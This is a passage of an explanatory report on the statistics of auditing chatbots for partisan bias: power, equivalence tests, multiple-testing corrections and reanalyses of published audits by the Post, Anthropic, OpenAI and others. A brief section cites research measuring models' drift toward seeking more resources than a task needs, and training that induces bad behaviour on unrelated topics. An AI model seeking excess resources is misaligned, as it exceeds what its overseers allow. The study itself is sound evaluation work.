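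With 50 claims a side and one wording, the invented audit can never pass this test. Its 90% interval extends 16 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimated gap of zero would be consistent with a true gap of up to 16 points in either direction.

The limit has to be about 2.93 standard errors from zero for a model with no gap to pass 80% of the time. This is 1.645 for the interval plus 1.28 for variation in the estimate, which can err in either direction. A limit of 5 points then requires a standard error of 1.7 points, or about 1,010 claims a side with ten wordings. With 500 claims a side and the same ten wordings, a model with no gap would pass only 45% of the time. If the true gap were 2 points, the auditor would need about 3,700 claims a side for an 80% chance of showing that it is within ±5 points.

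A gap can be statistically significant and still lie within the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used equivalence tests to check whether methods that make a model run more efficiently also make its answers worse. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the limit was ±0.3 points. One method should in theory have had no effect, but it lowered the ratings of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.14 points (95% interval −0.27 to −0.01). The loss of quality was therefore probably real, but too small to matter by the chosen standard. A large hedging audit could likewise find a gap of 2 points that is clearly above zero and below 5.

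### Null tests and positive controls

An auditor can also check in practice whether the audit reads zero when there is no gap and detects a gap when there is one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapted the earlier method to measure whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. The main test of this tendency used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and another model judged whether each answer was acceptable.

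For the null test, every model version answered all questions twice, so any difference between the two runs had to be noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance.

For the positive control, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. Earlier research had linked such training to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. The model's share of acceptable answers was 12 points lower (interval 8 to 17) than that of a version trained on correct advice. Because the test detected this expected change, a null result from it is more informative than it would be without the control.

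Kaplan also reports the smallest detectable drift, calculated as 2.8 standard errors, which ranged from about 3 to 11 points for the tests with 30 questions. This is much lower than the invented audit's 27 points, mainly because both versions of a model answered the same questions, so differences between questions largely cancelled out. The lowest figures also came from a model that already gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, which left little room for variation.

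For results with no detectable change, Kaplan gives an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B's answers stayed within 3 points of those of the version trained on correct advice. But the model reasoned before answering in that test, and with reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. A bound on a hedging gap would similarly apply only to the settings the auditor tested.

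The same checks would need changes in a hedging audit. If the auditor asked about the same 100 claims twice in the same wording, the difference between the two runs would reflect only the noise from sampling the model's answers. In the invented audit, the auditor would then estimate a standard error of 6.0 points instead of 9.6. Kaplan's null test also misses some noise, since readings of one unchanged model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points.

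A better null test for hedging would divide one side's claims at random into two groups and treat the difference between them as if it were a partisan gap. This would include the noise from the choice of claims, but not how much the gap varies across wordings. As a positive control, the auditor could instruct the model to present right-coded rumours as open questions and check that the measured gap grows.

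### Who decides how small is small enough

Statistics can show whether a gap is probably within ±5 points, but not whether 5 points is acceptable. For the earlier of the two instruments, Kaplan set the limit at 0.3 rating points because this matched the precision of the pilot studies and was smaller than any effect the judge model had labeled noticeable. No comparable standard exists for hedging. A user who asks one question would never notice a 5-point gap, but if a chatbot answered a million questions about each side's false claims, that gap would mean 50,000 more hedged answers for one side.

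The people who commission an audit often have an interest in the limit, since a wide one helps a company accused of bias and a narrow one helps its critics. A wide limit also requires less testing. For a model with no gap, showing that the gap is within ±10 points takes about 190 claims a side with ten wordings, compared with 1,010 for ±5. A limit of ±2 would take at least 20 wordings, and even with 50 it would take about 6,400 claims a side.

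The limit should also depend on how often the model hedges. A 5-point gap may seem minor in a model that hedges on 30% of claims, but not in one that hedges on 5%. An auditor could set limits on both the difference between the two sides' hedging rates and their ratio.

The auditor should publish the limit before collecting any answers, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the result satisfies. Kaplan acknowledges that the drift study's reference limit of ±5 points guided the planning but was not fixed before the measurements. Reporting the equivalence bound reduces this problem because readers can compare the bound with their own limit. For the invented audit's estimate of +6 points, the bound would be ±22 points.

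## Testing many models, topics and measures at once

When no gap exists, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and audits usually run more than one test. Suppose the auditor puts the 100 claims of the invented audit to six models, sorts them into five equal topics such as elections and health, and records whether each answer hedges, refuses to respond or cites a source. Comparing the two sides for every combination takes 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 tests. Even if the models treated both sides alike on all three measures, an average of 4.5 tests would be significant. The auditor could publish these false alarms as a list of biases, each with a model, a topic and a direction.

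Small real gaps would hardly change the expected number of significant results. Each topic has only ten claims per side, so the standard error of a gap within one topic is 20.7 points and the smallest detectable gap is 58 points. If all 90 true gaps were 5 points, and the other two measures were as noisy as hedging, the auditor would expect 5.1 significant results, compared with 4.5 if there were no gaps.

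The 90 tests are not independent, because all six models answer the same claims. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%. If the right-coded health claims on the list happen to be ones that models tend to hedge on, several models will show a positive gap on health at once. The expected number of false positives is still 4.5, but they come in clusters, so finding the same significant gap in five models does not provide five independent confirmations.

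### Which tests belong together

Statisticians correct for multiple tests by controlling an error rate over a set of tests, which they call a family. The auditor has to decide which tests to include in the family. A company that wants to know about its own model would use the 15 of the 90 tests that cover that model. A newspaper that searches all the results for the most striking one needs a family of 90. An auditor who mainly wants each model's overall hedging gap can use a family of six and label the other tests exploratory.

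A smaller family of tests has a less strict significance threshold. If the auditor treats each model as its own family and limits the chance of any false positive to 5% per model, the chance of at least one among the six models is about 26%, assuming that the models' errors are independent. That is acceptable if six companies each read their own result, but not if the worst model is picked out for a headline. Because changing the family can make a non-significant result significant, the auditor should choose it before seeing the answers.

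### Three corrections worked by hand

Suppose another audit tests one hedging gap in each of eight models. The table lists its P values from smallest to largest, with the threshold each correction sets.

| Rank | P value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
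| 4 | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Significant results | 6 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight, which gives 0.00625, and only the first result passes. Holm's method starts with the same threshold, but after each pass it divides 0.05 by the number of tests that remain. The second P value, 0.007, is below 0.05/7 and passes. The third is above 0.05/6, so the procedure stops.

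Both methods keep the chance of even one false positive in the family at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Dependence only makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) write in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that it implicitly assumes independent tests. Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so an auditor who only needs a list of significant gaps has no reason to prefer Bonferroni.

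The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the P values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest P value that is below its own threshold and counts that result, and all those with smaller P values, as significant. Here that is the fourth, 0.024, so the third also counts, although its P value of 0.020 is above its threshold. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it allows more false positives when there are more discoveries. An audit with 40 significant gaps could contain two false ones on average. The 5% is an average over many audits, so the share of false results among these four could be higher. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain ways.

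Whether a comparison passes also depends on the other comparisons in the family. If the auditor added five comparisons that were sure to be highly significant, the P value of 0.038 would move to rank 10 of 13. Its threshold would rise to 0.0385 and it would pass, although the evidence about that model had not changed.

### The cost for a small audit

With all 100 claims and one wording, the invented audit has 8% power to detect a 5-point gap. A Bonferroni correction for six models reduces that to less than 2% and raises the smallest detectable gap from 27 to 34 points. A true 5-point gap would then be significant only if the audit estimated it at 25 points or more, so significant results would exaggerate the gap even more than they do without the correction.

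A Bonferroni correction for the 90 tests by topic raises the smallest detectable gap from 58 to about 89 points. A model would show a gap that large only if it hedged on nearly every claim from one side and almost none from the other. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure loses less power than Bonferroni when many gaps are real and easy to detect, but an audit this small would produce few low P values, so the two methods' thresholds would be close.

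Correcting for multiple tests also reduces power in larger audits. With 890 claims per side and ten wordings, correcting for six models lowers the power to detect a 5-point gap from 80% to 56%, and the auditor would need about 1,750 claims per side to restore 80% power. Correcting for all 90 tests would require about 4,500 claims per side in every topic.

An audit that asks fewer questions needs less data. The auditor can name one primary test in advance, such as one model's hedging gap over all topics, and test it at the 5% level. The auditor can then report the other results with their intervals and note that 90 tests would produce 4.5 false positives on average if no real gaps existed. Gelman and colleagues consider such a note at least as helpful as a formal correction.

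### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima object to the aim of these corrections as well as their drawbacks. A false positive requires a true effect of exactly zero, which they consider rare in social science. Few language models would treat the two sides exactly alike either, so it is more useful to ask which way a gap goes and how large it is. Gelman, Hill and Yajima recommend partial pooling with a multilevel model, which moves each estimate towards the group average and moves noisy estimates furthest. Corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the confidence intervals.

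Gelman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated studies, based on real data from eight schools that coached students for the SAT, an American university admission test. The true effects of coaching differed little between schools compared with the noise. Without correction, 47% of the studies found at least one significant difference between two schools, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 5% of the studies found at least one significant difference, and 89% of the significant differences had the right sign.

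Partial pooling also misses some real differences. When the simulated effects varied twice as much, 3% of the differences were significant with partial pooling, compared with 12% with separate tests. But partial pooling adapts to the data, which a fixed correction can't do. For mathematics scores in American states, where the true differences are large, it showed more clear differences than an analysis that controlled the false discovery rate.

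In the invented audit, pooling would pull estimates strongly toward the average. If one model's true gaps varied across topics with a standard deviation of 5 points, an estimate 40 points above the average would end up only about 2 points above it. An adjustment that large is reasonable when the estimate comes from ten claims a side.

The method assumes that, before seeing the data, the auditor has no reason to expect a larger gap in one group than in another. This assumption may be acceptable for topics, and the auditor can add known differences between topics to the model. It is harder to defend for gaps in hedging, refusals and citations, which measure different things. Gelman and colleagues give a similar example of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, and say that nobody should model the 120 combinations as interchangeable. They add that classical corrections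 also treat all comparisons alike.

Pooling has two further problems that are specific to audits. If one of six models has a large real gap and the other five have none, pooling moves that model's estimated gap towards the others, so its competitors' results would make a biased model look better. And if the wording or the judge shifts every gap in the same direction, the average is also wrong, and pooling moves all the estimates towards it.

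### A correction in practice

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports results both before and after correction. It studies how short cues sway a model's choice between two options, rather than how models hedge. In its triage task, the model chose which of two groups of people to save from death. The study also adapted BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts. Models from five families answered each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the matching cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save", followed by the name of a group.

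The table covers the conditions in which the model had seemed neutral without a cue. Each condition combines a model, a type of scenario and a type of cue. A model was asymmetric if one cue moved its choices more than the opposite cue did. The correction for multiple testing is Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Neutral conditions | Asymmetric before correction | Asymmetric after correction |
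|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 135 | 44.4% | 43.0% |
| BBQ | 28 | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 8.8% | 3.4% |

The percentages correspond to a fall from 60 to 58 conditions on triage, from 11 to 8 on BBQ and from 13 to 5 on DailyDilemmas. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results in each of the two larger sets, triage and DailyDilemmas. Seven is a small share of the 60 on triage but more than half of the 13 on DailyDilemmas, so the evidence for asymmetry is strong on triage and weak on DailyDilemmas.

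The choice of family also affected the significance threshold here. Blandfort and colleagues corrected each benchmark separately. If each family consisted of the neutral conditions in the table, the P value threshold was about 0.021 on triage and 0.0017 on DailyDilemmas. Correcting all 310 conditions as one family would have raised the DailyDilemmas threshold to at least 0.01, because triage had many small P values.

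Corrections for multiple testing depend on accurate P values. In tests of safety and political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included variation from sources such as the prompt and the judge. If standard errors were too small by that much, each test would still produce a false positive 10% to 30% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests.

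### Choices that readers never see

An auditor may also try several wordings, judges or ways of coding which side each claim belongs to, and report only one. If the gap in the invented audit were zero on average, an auditor who tried five wordings on the same claims would still find a significant gap with at least one of them about 20% of the time, even with correct standard errors. Readers who see only that wording can't correct for the other four.

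Auditors have even more flexibility in how they code claims as left or right, because changing the coding requires no new answers. The invented audit's 6-point gap came from 14 hedges on 50 left-coded claims and 17 on 50 right-coded ones. Suppose five of the hedged left-coded claims are popular on both sides, and the auditor recodes them as right-coded after seeing the answers. The counts become 9 of 45 and 22 of 55, the gap grows to 20 points, and the P value falls from about 0.5 to about 0.025.

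This problem can arise even if the auditor doesn't run every alternative or intend to mislead anyone. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study that reported that 52% of very attractive people's babies were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else, with a P value of 0.015. They counted 20 reasonable comparisons in the same data, including ones that divided the five-point attractiveness scale differently. A Bonferroni correction for these would require a P value of 0.0025. Anyone who chooses a comparison because the data make it look promising has in effect searched the others too.

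Researchers have similar freedom in how they instruct a judge model. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. On a scale where 50 is a tie, the first model's average score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, so which model came out slightly ahead depended on the instructions. Even when the default instructions were repeated unchanged, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point, but that was enough to rank the first model 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models in three identical runs.

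Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices affect conclusions in social science. They had 18 models perform 37 labelling tasks from published studies, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels changed whether the effect was significant, or reversed the sign of a significant effect.

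For the best models, about 31% of conclusions were wrong when hypotheses with and without a significant effect in the human labels were weighted equally. With GPT-4o, 26.3% of the hypotheses without an effect became significant, and 36.0% of those with an effect lost it or changed sign. These rates are averages over ordinary prompts, so the errors occur without manipulation. The human labels were also imperfect, and some disagreements arose because a P value fell just on the other side of 0.05.

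By deliberately choosing among at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, a researcher could reverse 68.3% of the significant effects, meaning that at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. A typical combination reversed between 4% and 16%, depending on the model. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination produced an effect. Small, weak models account for part of this, but the figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger models made fewer errors in the study, so current ones may do better.

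Baumann and colleagues studied labels for texts that people had written, not hedging in chatbots' answers. But a partisan audit compares two groups of labelled texts in the same way, and the auditor has the same choice of judges and prompts. Auditors who use human labels have less room to search through alternatives, because each new set of labels takes time and money.

### Preregistration and reporting every specification

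Auditors can limit their freedom to choose among analyses by preregistering, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a hedging audit, the plan would list the claims and the partisan side of each, the wordings, the judge and its rubric, the primary test, and the group of tests covered by any correction for multiple comparisons. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every choice of model and prompt and then reporting every registered combination, so that nobody can pick one afterwards.

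Preregistration has drawbacks. The auditor may discover halfway through that the rubric misclassifies a common type of answer, and then has to keep a bad rule or report a departure from the plan. A pilot can prevent some of this, but it should use claims that are not in the main audit, and these are scarce. Publishing the claims early would also let a company correct its model's answers to just those claims. The auditor can instead deposit the list with a third party and release it with the results.

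Chatbots answer within seconds, so an auditor could also run the whole audit in private, keep the analysis that gives the desired result and then register it as a plan. Committing to test a model that its developer has not yet released would prevent this, but the auditor would have to wait for the release and could not choose the model.

Another remedy is a multiverse analysis, which reports the result for every reasonable combination of choices. Five wordings, three judges, two rubrics and two ways of coding borderline claims make 60 combinations. For one model and 100 claims, this takes only 500 answers and 3,000 labels, but readers then have 60 hedging gaps to interpret. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) presents a larger example, a reanalysis of one study with 960 combinations spread over six charts.

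The 60 results are also not independent evidence, because they all come from the same claims. Even if 40 of them were significant, an unlucky selection of claims could be the cause. The auditor decides which specifications are reasonable, and could hide a real gap by including several poor judges. For evaluations that depend on individual verdicts, Yorke recommends a smaller version of this analysis. The evaluator picks a few plausible judge setups in advance, runs each twice and reports how much the overall score and the individual verdicts change.

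Averaging over the registered wordings and judges gives a single estimate, which leaves the auditor fewer results to choose from. Messing estimates that this design reduces the potential range for gaming a benchmark by about 43%. The auditor should still publish the gap for each judge, because an average can hide a judge whose errors favour one side.

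## What published audits can and cannot show

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how many reported partisan gaps are small enough to be noise, so a reader has to judge the audits one at a time. Most of the well-known audits ask about policy instead of false claims, so they don't measure hedging gaps, but the same four sources of noise affect them. Noise could explain most of their close rankings but few of the large differences they report. The number of questions usually limits an audit more than the number of answers or raters does. Intervals and P values marked as recalculated are this report's own calculations from the audits' published percentages.

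### The Washington Post's thirty questions

In his June 2026 audit, Schaul asked six models the same policy questions and sorted the answers by hand into those with only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 30, and the academic study that supplied the questions also had 30. The Decoder lists each model's share of left-only answers. The last column of the table adds 95% intervals, recalculated using Wilson's method and treating the questions as a random sample of policy questions.

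| Model | Left-only answers | Share | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 of 30 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Gab Arya | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 30 | 43% | 27–61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 of 30 | 40% | 25–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 30 | 7% | 2–21% |

GPT-5.5's lean is too large to be due to chance in which questions were on the list. The model gave left-only answers to 24 questions and a right-only answer to one. A model equally prone to both would almost never produce such an uneven split (recalculated P below 0.001).

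The models' rankings are less certain. All six models answered the same questions, so an exact test of two models uses only the questions on which they differ. If each model answers a given question consistently, the test can't reach significance unless the two totals differ by at least six questions, or 20 points. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek differ by three questions, and Claude and Grok by one. A different set of 30 questions could easily reverse the order within either pair. GPT-5.5 and Claude differ by 11 questions, which is significant however their answers overlap (recalculated P between 0.001 and 0.035). But that difference might not remain significant after correcting for all 15 comparisons between models.

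Schaul also asked each model every question five times, and the shares stayed relatively stable, so nearly all the noise comes from the choice of questions, which repetition doesn't reduce. Treating the 150 answers per model as independent would therefore make the interval for GPT-5.5 too narrow, at 73–86%.

Every model in the test received a system prompt, instructions that precede the user's question, telling it to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Anthropic replied that the test does not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude generally has more space for context. Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini, and OpenAI could not replicate the findings at all.

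The Post's audit is still good evidence of a large difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini under this one prompt. The Post took its questions and most of its prompt from academic research, although the researchers had asked for longer answers. It applied the same 30-word limit to every model, and Gemini still presented both sides in 28 of its 30 answers, so 30 words are enough for two short arguments. A second labeller, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the reporter on 98% of the answers.

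### The same questions under other prompts

A critic of the audit reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and published the results online. The critic's result for GPT-5.5 with the Post's prompt was similar to the Post's, so OpenAI's failure to replicate the finding is hard to explain by chance. The critic then removed the word limit, the whole system prompt, and some of the questions, in that order. The percentages are consistent with five answers per question, which gives 150 answers for the full list and 95 for the shortened one, and implies that the critic kept 19 of the 30 questions.

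| Condition | Questions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | 30 | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 30 | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 30 | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fewer questions | 19 | 15.8% | 0% |

These figures mix two changes. From the first row to the third, the prompt changes but the questions stay the same, so the 46-point fall for GPT-5.5 is an effect of wording. The fall is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. It would be significant (recalculated P below 0.01) even if the critic's 150 answers carried no more information than 30, one for each question. The first step, from 80% to 62%, is less certain. It equals about five questions, and P would be about 0.06 if five questions had switched completely while the rest stayed the same. A small shift on many questions would be stronger evidence.

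The fourth row uses the same prompt and answers as the third but fewer questions. The critic kept only questions for which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed, for instance, the question of whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers in 36 of the 55 removed cases (65%) and 15 of the 95 remaining ones (16%). The final fall of 18 points therefore comes entirely from removing the questions on which the model was most one-sided.

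The exclusion rule is sensible, since an answer that rejects wars of conquest is weak evidence of a left-wing lean. But the critic chose it after the Post had published its results, and a threshold of 20% or 40% might have kept different questions. The short list also has only 19 questions. The recalculated interval for GPT-5.5's 15.8% is 10–24% if all 95 answers count separately, but 6–38% if each question counts once. For Claude, no left-only answers on the 19 questions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Counting each question once assumes that a model answers a question the same way every time, so it is somewhat too cautious, but counting every answer separately is much too optimistic.

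The result also depends on what counts as a lean. The critic rescored the last set of answers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as judges, counting even a slight preference for one side as a lean. By that standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left. With each question counted once, the interval for GPT-5.5 is 50–88% (recalculated). So the critic's data support the Post's conclusion that GPT-5.5 leans left on policy questions, but not the impression that ChatGPT usually hides the other side's arguments.

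The critic also removed the prompt's sentences one at a time. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests an argument for one side. The differences between these versions were within the margin of error, so this explanation is a guess. The broader pattern agrees with *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), which found that sampling settings had limited influence on models' scores in a political questionnaire, but prompt wording affected them. An auditor who repeats one prompt five times therefore tests only sampling variation, which is less likely to change the answer than a change in wording.

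Much of an effect like this could cancel out when an auditor compares hedging between the two sides, but an auditor who limits answers to 30 words should still expect a different hedging rate from the one users see.

### Ten thousand raters and the same thirty questions

The Post's questions come from a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They gave 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). For 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven.

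Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 250 for each combination of model and question. If 250 people each judged whether an answer leans left, the standard error of the resulting percentage would be about 3 points, so the study can measure how the public sees a particular answer quite precisely. It also reduces a problem in most audits, where one reporter or one judge model decides what counts as partisan.

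More raters, however, can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using few questions. Nearly all models seemed to lean left on 60% of the questions, with a recalculated interval of 42–75% if the 30 questions are treated as a sample of policy questions in general. Ten times as many raters would not narrow that interval. A hedging audit that tested only 30 claims would have the same limitation, even if a hundred people labeled each answer.

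Rankings can be unstable even when the questions are the same, as a comparison of this study with the Post's audit shows. Harrison reports that, on average, people saw DeepSeek's models as statistically indistinguishable from neutral and those of Elon Musk's xAI as the second most slanted. In the Post's test a year later, DeepSeek's model gave the second-highest share of left-only answers, and xAI's Grok gave the second-lowest. The reversal may reflect other differences between the tests. The Post tested newer models, used shorter answers, and counted arguments, whereas the Stanford study asked people for their impressions. OpenAI's models were the most slanted in both tests, and Google's were the least.

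The researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance, and people then saw less bias in the answers and trusted them more. Like the critic's rerun, this suggests that a measured slant depends on the prompt as well as the model. Perceived slant is also a poor measure of a hedging gap, because people who believe a right-coded rumour could see a plain correction of it as left-leaning, even if the model corrects left-coded rumours just as plainly. Hall told Harrison that his group planned to study questions on which the facts are clear.

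### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic tested even-handedness on a much larger scale in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic called the differences among the top four very small.

The 3-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet could be noise, depending on how strongly results for pairs on the same topic are correlated. Each topic has about nine pairs, and a model that treats the two sides unevenly in one request about abortion may do so in others. If the results of any two pairs on the same topic have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + 8ρ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The recalculated figures below treat each score as the share of pairs that the model handled evenly and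 assume that the two models' results are unrelated.

| Correlation within a topic | Standard error of the difference | P value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clustering) | 0.8 points | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 points | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 points | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 0.09 |

Gemini's lead over Sonnet looks firmly established if there is no clustering, but it stops being significant at a correlation of about a third. Correcting for the six comparisons among the top four models would lower that limit. The true standard errors may be smaller than these, because both models answered the same prompts. A 1-point difference, like the one between the two Claude models, isn't significant even without clustering. Llama's score is far too low to be explained by noise, whatever the correlation, and the 5-point difference between GPT-5 and Sonnet remains significant up to a correlation of about 0.6.

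Anthropic describes the top four models as similar, but showing this would require an equivalence test. If "similar" means within 5 points, the 90% interval for the difference between Gemini and Sonnet stays within that limit only if the correlation within a topic is below about 0.17. The claim is plausible, but the rounded scores alone don't establish it.

Anthropic warns that every run generates new answers and that results may fluctuate "somewhat beyond the reported confidence intervals". This can happen even when the intervals are correct. If all the noise came from generating new answers, a second run would vary as much as the first, and about one rerun in six would fall outside the first run's 95% interval. Fewer should fall outside if the intervals also allow for the choice of prompts, which a rerun leaves unchanged. Frequent misses would then suggest that the intervals are too narrow.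 Anthropic has released the prompts and the grading instructions, so others can rerun the audit to check.

Confidence intervals do not account for every source of error. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet acknowledged opposing views in 28% of its answers, then corrected this to 35% eleven days later. That seven-point correction is more than twice the spread among the top four even-handedness scores. The Claude models, Grok and Llama also ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions on even-handedness, and Anthropic found that such prompts can appreciably change the results. GPT-5's lower score may therefore be partly due to the difference in set-up.

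Opus 4.1 scored 46%, Grok 34% and Llama 31% on acknowledging opposing views, the measure closest to hedging. Anthropic's post gives one figure per model and doesn't separate left-leaning from right-leaning prompts, so readers can't calculate a partisan gap from it. The design would suit a hedging audit well. Assuming the variances of the invented audit, an audit with 150 claims per side, each in nine wordings, would have a smallest detectable gap of 10.8 points, or 7.7 points if matched pairs had a correlation of 0.6. Even an audit this large would probably miss a gap of 5 points.

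### OpenAI's asymmetry

In October 2025, OpenAI tested four of its own models with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On OpenAI's bias scale from 0 to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the company says the two GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero, so a low score doesn't directly show how many answers were biased.

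The post reports that charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones, but it doesn't give the size of the difference or a confidence interval. The comparison uses about 100 prompts of each kind. If we assume that the difference between the two scores on a topic has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.02 and the smallest detectable difference would be 0.056. That is about half of GPT-4o's average score, so the comparison would reliably detect only a large asymmetry.

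The same asymmetry appeared across OpenAI's models, which makes a fluke of random sampling less likely. But the models all answered the same prompts, so if the liberal prompts happen to be angrier than the conservative ones, every model could show the asymmetry without treating the sides differently. One way to check would be to have a few hundred people rate the prompts for hostility without knowing the purpose of the test.

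OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it notes that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses dealt with contested politics, for example, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of those. The figure describes how often users encounter bias and does not show whether that bias favours one side.

Both companies tested models that they had replaced by the time of the Post's audit. Anthropic says it has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since February 2025, so readers interested in a current model can look for that model's report. To judge a partisan gap, they would need the result for each side, the number of distinct topics and an interval that accounts for those topics.

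### False statements about German parties

Of these audits, the one by Lachenmaier and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models correct falsehoods. Seven annotators judged whether each answer to a loaded question rejected the false statement about a party's position, went along with it or was imprecise. GPT-4o was the only one of the three models whose behaviour clearly depended on its knowledge. The shares of its answers in each category were as follows.

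| Party | Rejected | Imprecise | Went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 19.2% | 40.9% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 26.0% | 23.0% | 51.1% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26.1% | 23.0% | 50.9% |
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The study has three answers to each of 882 loaded questions, but the questions cover only 147 party positions, or about 37 per party. Each position is worded with six different verbs, such as "discover" and "regret". The 34-point difference between the AfD and the CDU/CSU is statistically significant even under the most pessimistic assumption, that all 18 answers about a position always agree. The standard error would then be 10.8 points and P about 0.002 (recalculated).

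A general difference between left and right is much less certain. Averaging the two parties on each side gives rejection rates of 43% on the right and 33% on the left. Counting every answer separately gives this 10-point difference a standard error of 1.8 points, which makes the evidence for it look overwhelming. Counting each position as one unit gives a standard error of 7.7 points and a P of about 0.18. The appropriate standard error is somewhere between the two, because GPT-4o gave more than one kind of answer to 39% of the questions when asked three times. More positions would not fully solve the problem, since the AfD accounts for the whole difference and the SPD and CDU/CSU have almost identical rates. With two parties on each side, it is hard to tell an effect of being on the right from an effect of being the AfD.

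Lachenmaier and colleagues also report that, on questions about party positions where GPT-4o had weak knowledge, it rejected the falsehood all three times for 25% of the AfD questions, compared with 8% for the CDU/CSU and none for the two left-leaning parties. The AfD percentages are consistent with as few as 24 questions, or four positions with six verbs each. The 25% would then be six questions, possibly all about a single position. One position out of four has a recalculated interval of 5–70%, so this part of the result is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

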